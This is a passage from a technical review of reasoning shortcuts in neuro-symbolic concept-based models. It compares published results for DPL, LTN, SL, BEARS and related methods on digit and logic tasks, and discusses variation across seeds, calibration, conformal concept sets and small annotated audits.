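| MNIST-EvenOdd | LTN | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | 0.87 / 0.37 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| Kand-Logic | LTN | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.26 |

The MNIST-EvenOdd results agree well between the two papers. The label F1 scores and their standard deviations match to two decimals, even though the papers list different seeds and training lengths, so the label scores may not be independent measurements.

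On Kand-Logic, DPL has almost the same concept F1 in both papers but very different label F1. In rsbench, its concept F1 is 0.25 but its labels are mostly correct, which suggests a shortcut. In the later paper, its label accuracy is 50%, no better than always giving the same answer, so it had not learned the task. Shorter training is a likely reason, since these models trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) instead of up to 40. The claim that prototypes raised DPL's concept F1 on this task from 25% to 94% therefore rests on comparing a successful model with one that never learned the labels, which concept F1 alone could not show.

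The effect of the entropy term is harder to reconcile between the two papers. For LTN on MNIST-EvenOdd, both list the same entropy weight, fuzzy operators and learning rate. With the entropy term, LTN had a concept F1 of 0.55 and a collapse of 0.08 in the later paper, but 0.05 and 0.70 in rsbench. The rsbench scores are close to the later paper's scores for LTN without the term, so the published rsbench runs may not have used it.

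### One labelled image per digit

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, one labelled image per digit raised LTN's concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd from 13% to 95%. A network turns these images, which serve as prototypes, and each new image into lists of numbers. It assigns higher probability to digits whose prototypes are closer to the new image. The network trains on the labelled images as well as the usual sums.

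The paper also reports several other ways to use concept labels, and their effects depend heavily on the framework. The table shows concept accuracy.

| Use of concept labels | Digit images labelled | LTN | SL | DPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Labels throughout training, no pre-training | 10 | 46% | 56% | 26% |
| Pre-training only | 10 | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Pre-training, then labels throughout training | 10 | 72% | 78% | 86% |
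| Pre-training again before every epoch | 10 | 27% | 95% | 84% |
| Prototypes | 10 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Every 4 and 9 labelled | about 3,360 | 26% | 30% | 1% |
| Every 4 and 9 labelled, with entropy term | about 3,360 | 98% | 38% | 97% |

The methods with ten labelled images, except prototypes, also used rotated, shifted and distorted copies of those images. The figure of 3,360 assumes that all training pairs are equally common.

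These results show why a concept score should be reported with the number of concept labels used. With ten labelled images, DPL's accuracy ranges from 26% to 97% depending on how it uses them, and without any it is 8%. A table that listed only "DPL" and its best score would make the framework look as if it had solved the problem from sums alone. The count of ten is slightly uncertain, because the listed prototype settings use one image per digit to form the prototype and one to test it, which makes two per digit unless the same image is used for both.

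DPL got only 1% of all digits right even when every 4 and 9 had a label. Since 4s and 9s make up a quarter of the images, it must have misread nearly all of the digits it had labels for. In principle, very few labels should be enough. If the extractor reads each image separately, one labeled even digit sets *a* to 0 and one labeled odd digit sets *b* to 0. That leaves only the intended solution, but training doesn't necessarily reach it.

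The labels account for only part of the improvement from 13% to 95%. The prototype version also replaced the rsbench network with a deeper one that classifies each digit separately, which may remove some shortcuts by itself. Pre-training the rsbench network on the same labelled images brought LTN to 51%. The remaining gain could come from the prototypes, the new network or both, and no experiment on this task tests the new network without prototypes. On Kand-Logic, the baselines got separate networks for shape and colour to match the prototype version. Pre-training was nearly as good as prototypes there, with concept accuracies of 90% to 92% compared with 91% to 94%.

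With prototypes, SL's label F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but its label accuracy was still 97%. The drop probably comes from how macro F1 averages over labels. If the model's few errors are all predictions of one label that never occurs as a true sum, that label has an F1 of 0. The three real sums have an F1 of about 0.985 each, so the average over four labels is 0.74. The same calculation reproduces LTN's label F1 of 0.71 from its accuracy of 91%.

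The improvement was much smaller on real dashcam images. On BDD-OIA, prototypes used 126 annotated images, and the small gain in DPL's concept F1 described earlier came with a drop in label F1 from 0.61 to 0.41. The dataset's annotations also limit what any method can achieve. According to the paper, annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, so an extractor that correctly detects someone crossing in front of a car at a red light may be scored as wrong.

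### Prototypes without a task-specific loss

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, also used one labelled image per concept. Their method, Soft-PNet, stores combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules. For two images whose digits sum to 10, it looks up digit pairs such as (2, 8) and (3, 7) and ranks them by how closely the images resemble the labelled examples of those digits. It then trains the network to favour the highest-ranked pairs.

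Over ten seeds, Soft-PNet classified 96% of the digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for an earlier method that also searches among valid combinations but ranks them only by the network's own predictions. On a 4 × 4 version of visual Sudoku, the figures were 99% and 32%. Unlike Soft-PNet, the earlier method had no labelled images to guide its search, so these comparisons mostly show the value of the labels.

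The prototype version of SL is a better comparison because it also uses one labelled image per concept. Galván-López and colleagues report that Soft-PNet matches or exceeds its concept accuracy, with label scores within one standard deviation. The prototype version of SL reaches this similar accuracy without stored solutions, although they conclude that labelled examples and stored solutions are both necessary. Soft-PNet has clearer practical benefits, since the same loss works for every task and training takes up to 50% less time per epoch.

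## How do results vary across random seeds, and what can be checked without concept labels?

On a task with shortcuts, two training runs with the same code and data can learn different concepts. If several concept maps fit the labels perfectly, the loss doesn't distinguish between them, so which one a run reaches can depend on the network's random starting weights. Song and Hoehndorf cite a 2024 result showing that, for extractors that treat concepts as independent, the best solutions form separate flat regions of the loss surface, and the starting weights determine which region training ends in. Training stays in that region because the loss can't go any lower.

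### Eight solutions to a four-bit exclusive-or

The four-bit XOR task from rsbench shows how much the seed could matter. Each bit has its own network. To get every label right, each network must either keep or invert its bit, and the number of inverted bits must be even.

| Bits inverted | Number of patterns | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100% |
| two | 6 | 50% |
| all four | 1 | 0% |

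If all eight patterns were equally likely, concept accuracy would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs. If one network read all four bits, it would have to keep or invert them all, so every run would score 0 or 1. The average would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would rise to 0.5.

DPL's concept accuracy on this task averaged 0.51 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the average that the models have no preference between the correct reading and the shortcut. But the small deviation doesn't fit runs that each learn one or the other. With five values and a deviation this small, none can be more than about 0.13 from the mean, so every run scored between roughly 0.38 and 0.64, and none read all the bits correctly. If each run had a 50% chance of learning the correct reading, all five would miss it only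 3% of the time.

Five runs can't rule out equal chances among all eight patterns, though. If the patterns were equally likely, there would be a 24% chance that all five runs inverted exactly two bits. But those runs would all score almost exactly 0.5, because DPL's 99% label accuracy leaves little room for other errors, and the deviation would be close to 0 instead of 0.06.

A network that reads the four bits jointly could explain the difference. It could assign any of eight label-preserving readings to each of the 16 bit combinations. If it assigned them at random and all combinations were equally common, accuracy would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25/√16, or 0.06, which matches the published figure. However, the paper describes a separate component for each digit. If collapse was computed on whole vectors, the reported value of 0.01 also counts against this explanation, because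 random assignment would leave about a third of the 16 vectors unused. Confusion matrices over whole vectors for each of the five runs would settle the question, but the published table gives only means and standard deviations.

### Why individual runs matter

An average of 0.5 can come from runs that are all half right or from a mix of perfect and useless runs. If some runs are perfect, an engineer can look for a way to identify them, but if every run is half right, training with more seeds is unlikely to help.

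Song and Hoehndorf's results on three-bit MNLogic look like a mixture of runs that read the concepts correctly and runs that swapped two of them. An extractor can swap bits A and B, but not the third bit, D, without changing any label. Given how often each combination of bits occurs in their data, A is 1 in about 16% of examples, B in 39% and both in 8%. An extractor that swaps A and B therefore has an F1 of 2 × 8/(16 + 39) = 0.29 on each. If it reads D correctly, its mean F1 over the three concepts is 0.53. If half of the runs swapped A and B and the other half read all three bits correctly, concept F1 would average 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

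Three methods had concept F1 scores close to these numbers over ten seeds: DPL with 0.775 ± 0.202, SPL with 0.776 ± 0.231 and Song and Hoehndorf's own method with 0.780 ± 0.234. All three got more than 99.8% of the labels right. Each run probably learned either a perfect extractor or a swapped one, depending on the seed, so that no single run had an F1 near 0.78. Song and Hoehndorf similarly attribute the large deviations to several concept maps being nearly interchangeable on this task.

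A method whose scores vary little across runs isn't necessarily better. HardPC strictly enforces additional rules, which a fifth of the training data violates, and it scored poorly in every run on the same task (0.520 ± 0.004).

Averaging confusion matrices over seeds can mislead too. Suppose a network classifies all four XOR bits correctly in half of the runs and inverts all of them in the other half. The averaged matrix shows 50% accuracy on each bit, the same as random guessing, although the network labels the bits consistently within each run.

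### Ten seeds on ordered digit addition

Song and Hoehndorf also trained five methods with ten seeds each on digit addition with the smaller digit first, and counted how many runs found the right concepts. They called a run "near-oracle" if its decoded concept F1 was above 0.85. They also grouped each method's ten concept maps using *k*-means, and chose the number of clusters based on how well separated the clusters were.

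| Method | Decoded concept F1 | Near-oracle runs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.222 ± 0.108 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| SPL | 0.208 ± 0.081 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| HardPC | 0.257 ± 0.074 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| BEARS, one member | 0.210 ± 0.122 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Song and Hoehndorf's method | 0.915 ± 0.199 | 9 of 10 | 2 |

The count of successful and failed runs describes the method better than the mean score. If nine runs have similar scores and one fails, a mean of 0.915 and a standard deviation of 0.199 imply that the nine scored about 0.98 and the failed run about 0.3. Someone who trains the model once therefore has a good chance of getting nearly perfect decoded concepts and a smaller chance of getting very bad ones.

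The raw scores, before decoding, were much lower. They had a mean of 0.498 and a standard deviation of 0.089 over ten runs, so no run can have scored above about 0.77. By the same threshold, none of the ten runs would pass on raw scores for any method in the table. Song and Hoehndorf similarly conclude that the full model resolves the shortcut in most runs, but that the network alone does not fully recover the concepts.

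The cluster counts are less informative. They rely on the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single cluster, so a method whose runs all learned the same map would probably also get a count of 2. The count doesn't show how many runs are in each cluster or whether either cluster is correct. DPL's third cluster may reflect failed training, since DPL got only 53% of the sums right on this task.

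### Comparing models without concept labels

Differences between seeds are useful when nobody has annotated the concepts. An evaluator can look for ambiguity as follows:

1. Train several models with different seeds and keep those with nearly perfect label accuracy.
2. Run them on the same images and compare their concept predictions.
3. For each image, average the models' concept probabilities and compute the entropy of the average, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

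The entropy is 0 if all the models confidently give the same reading, and it rises as their readings spread out. For example, three runs on MNIST-Half could each reach a different one of the three solutions available to an extractor with five outputs.

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.10 |
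| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.10 |

Averaging the probabilities across runs reveals a problem that no single run's probabilities show, because each run is fully confident. The calculation uses no concept labels, and the evaluator only needs to look at a few high-entropy images to see which digits are affected.

If two models get every label right but confidently assign different concepts to the same image, at least one of them is wrong about the concepts, and the labels can't be used to tell which. Such disagreement therefore proves that the task is ambiguous. The proof requires nearly perfect label accuracy, since two models that each get 10% of the labels wrong may disagree because of ordinary mistakes.

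Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because all the runs may favour the same shortcut. If the eight XOR patterns were equally likely, the chance of five runs all learning the same one would be 1 in 4,096, so agreement would suggest that something favours that pattern. The cause could be evidence in the data for the true concepts, or the network's tendency to learn simple solutions.

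Adding rules can also make runs agree. On the six-concept driving task, Song and Hoehndorf's method had a concept F1 of 0.332 ± 0.041 without its soft traffic rules. With even a low weight on those rules, the ten runs had almost identical scores, 0.361 with a deviation below 0.001, though their concepts were still far from correct. Song and Hoehndorf attribute the low variation to the rules steering every run towards the same interpretation of traffic.

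### Ensembles trained to disagree

Ordinary seeds may miss some solutions, so BEARS deliberately searches for different ones. Marconato and colleagues train its extractors one after another. Each new extractor must predict the labels well, but training also rewards uncertainty and concept probabilities that differ from the ensemble's average. The final prediction averages all the members. In theory, covering every possible shortcut could take as many members as there are solutions, but the BEARS experiments needed only five to ten. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

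They evaluated the result with expected calibration error (ECE), which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An evaluator sorts the concept predictions into groups by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in group *b*, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0. Unlike entropy, this calculation needs annotated concepts.

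The table shows concept ECE on MNIST-Half, averaged over five seeds. Deep ensembles are an older method that averages several networks without taking the rules into account.

| Framework | Single model | Deep ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| SL | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| LTN | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The deep-ensemble column suggests that agreement between ordinary runs is not a reliable sign of correct concepts. For LTN, ensembling hardly changed the calibration error. Averaging members that had learned different shortcuts would have lowered both the confidence and the error, so the members must mostly have agreed on the same wrong digits.

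The published ECEs of 0.69 to 0.71 are more useful for comparing the columns than as absolute levels, because they must come from a different way of grouping or averaging than the formula above. Under that formula, an extractor that is always fully confident and gets 43% of the digits right, as these models did, has an ECE of 0.57. If a separate yes-or-no output is scored for each of the five digit values, the same extractor's ECE is 0.57 × 2/5 = 0.23, because each misread digit makes two of the five outputs wrong. Song and Hoehndorf, whose extractor has such outputs, report 0.233 for DPL.

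Low calibration error doesn't mean that the concepts are right either. The average of the three MNIST-Half runs above assigns a probability of one third to the correct value of each 2. If ties are broken at random, it is also right a third of the time, so its ECE is 0 even though it misreads most 2s, 3s and 4s. Averaging does give the user a better warning that these concepts may be wrong.

Song and Hoehndorf's experiments with BEARS support this distinction. On their version of MNIST-Half, increasing the ensemble from one member to three halved the calibration error, from 0.233 to 0.118, but barely changed concept F1, which went from 0.271 to 0.296. On three-bit MNLogic, where ordinary training often seems to find the right concepts, the same change lowered F1 from 0.728 to 0.521 and raised calibration error from 0.143 to 0.177. BEARS forces its extractors to disagree, which can push some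 of them away from a correct solution.

BEARS may exaggerate the ambiguity. It was uncertain about every MNIST-Half digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues consider this correct because they regard 0 as the only digit that the training data determine. But if an extractor reads each image separately, the sum 0 + 1 = 1 also determines the digit 1. If it reads both images together, it can read the pair (0, 1) as (1, 0), so even 0 isn't fully determined.

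The uncertainty can still help decide what to annotate. On Kand-Logic, Marconato and colleagues started DPL with ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain concepts. When they used BEARS to estimate the uncertainty, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or by the uncertainty of ordinary DPL.

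### Concept sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both concepts and labels. Its method, COCOCO, builds a concept set and a label set, then removes every concept vector that leads to no label in the label set and every label that no remaining concept vector supports.

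The guarantee requires examples of each concept that are annotated with its true value and drawn from the same distribution as later inputs. The method uses them to decide how large the sets must be. The examples for different concepts can come from different images, so nobody has to annotate every concept in an image. Bortolotti and colleagues used 20% of each test set for this. If they used the rsbench test set for MNIST-EvenOdd, that is 192 digit pairs.

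On that task, DPL without concept supervision predicted only 13% of the pairs correctly. The initial concept sets had to include all 100 possible pairs to reach 90% coverage. COCOCO reduced the sets to 12.1 pairs on average and still covered the true pair 90% of the time.

That reduction came entirely from the sums. The initial sets excluded nothing, so the final sets contain every pair that adds up to one of the predicted sums. The label sets had 1.55 sums on average, and the three sums in the training data (6, 10 and 12) can each be formed by seven to nine ordered pairs, which accounts for the 12 pairs in the final sets. The extractor contributed no information about which of these pairs was in the image. The size of the sets before COCOCO uses the labels is a useful measure of concept quality, because a guarantee of 90% coverage means little if the set contains every possible answer.

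### A small annotated audit

A few annotations are enough to detect a badly wrong extractor. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 randomly chosen concept instances and finds that the extractor got 50 of them right. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.5 \pm 0.098$$

or about 40% to 60%. This rules out an accuracy of 90%, whatever the label accuracy is. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 instances. If the extractor gets all 100 right, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 97%.

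The calculation assumes that the instances are independent, but concepts from the same image often aren't. A model that learns one of the MNIST-Half shortcuts gets either both digits of a training pair right or both wrong, so 100 digits from 50 pairs provide only 50 independent observations, and the interval widens to 36–64%. Labelling one randomly chosen digit from each of 100 pairs avoids the problem.

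Random sampling is also a poor way to check rare concepts. If 5% of images contain a cyclist, a random sample of 100 will include about five, too few to estimate how many cyclists the extractor misses. The evaluator can add images where the models disagree or the extractor reports a cyclist, but has to score them separately because they don't represent ordinary inputs.

Even fewer labels may be enough if some of the possible shortcuts are known. In the four-bit XOR task with separate networks, one image with all four bits annotated shows which bits a run inverts, except when a network occasionally misclassifies a bit.

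The confidence interval accounts only for the choice of images and applies only to the audited model. Another seed may produce an extractor with very different concepts. But the evaluator can score every run with the same 100 annotations, so auditing ten seeds takes more computing time but no more labelling.
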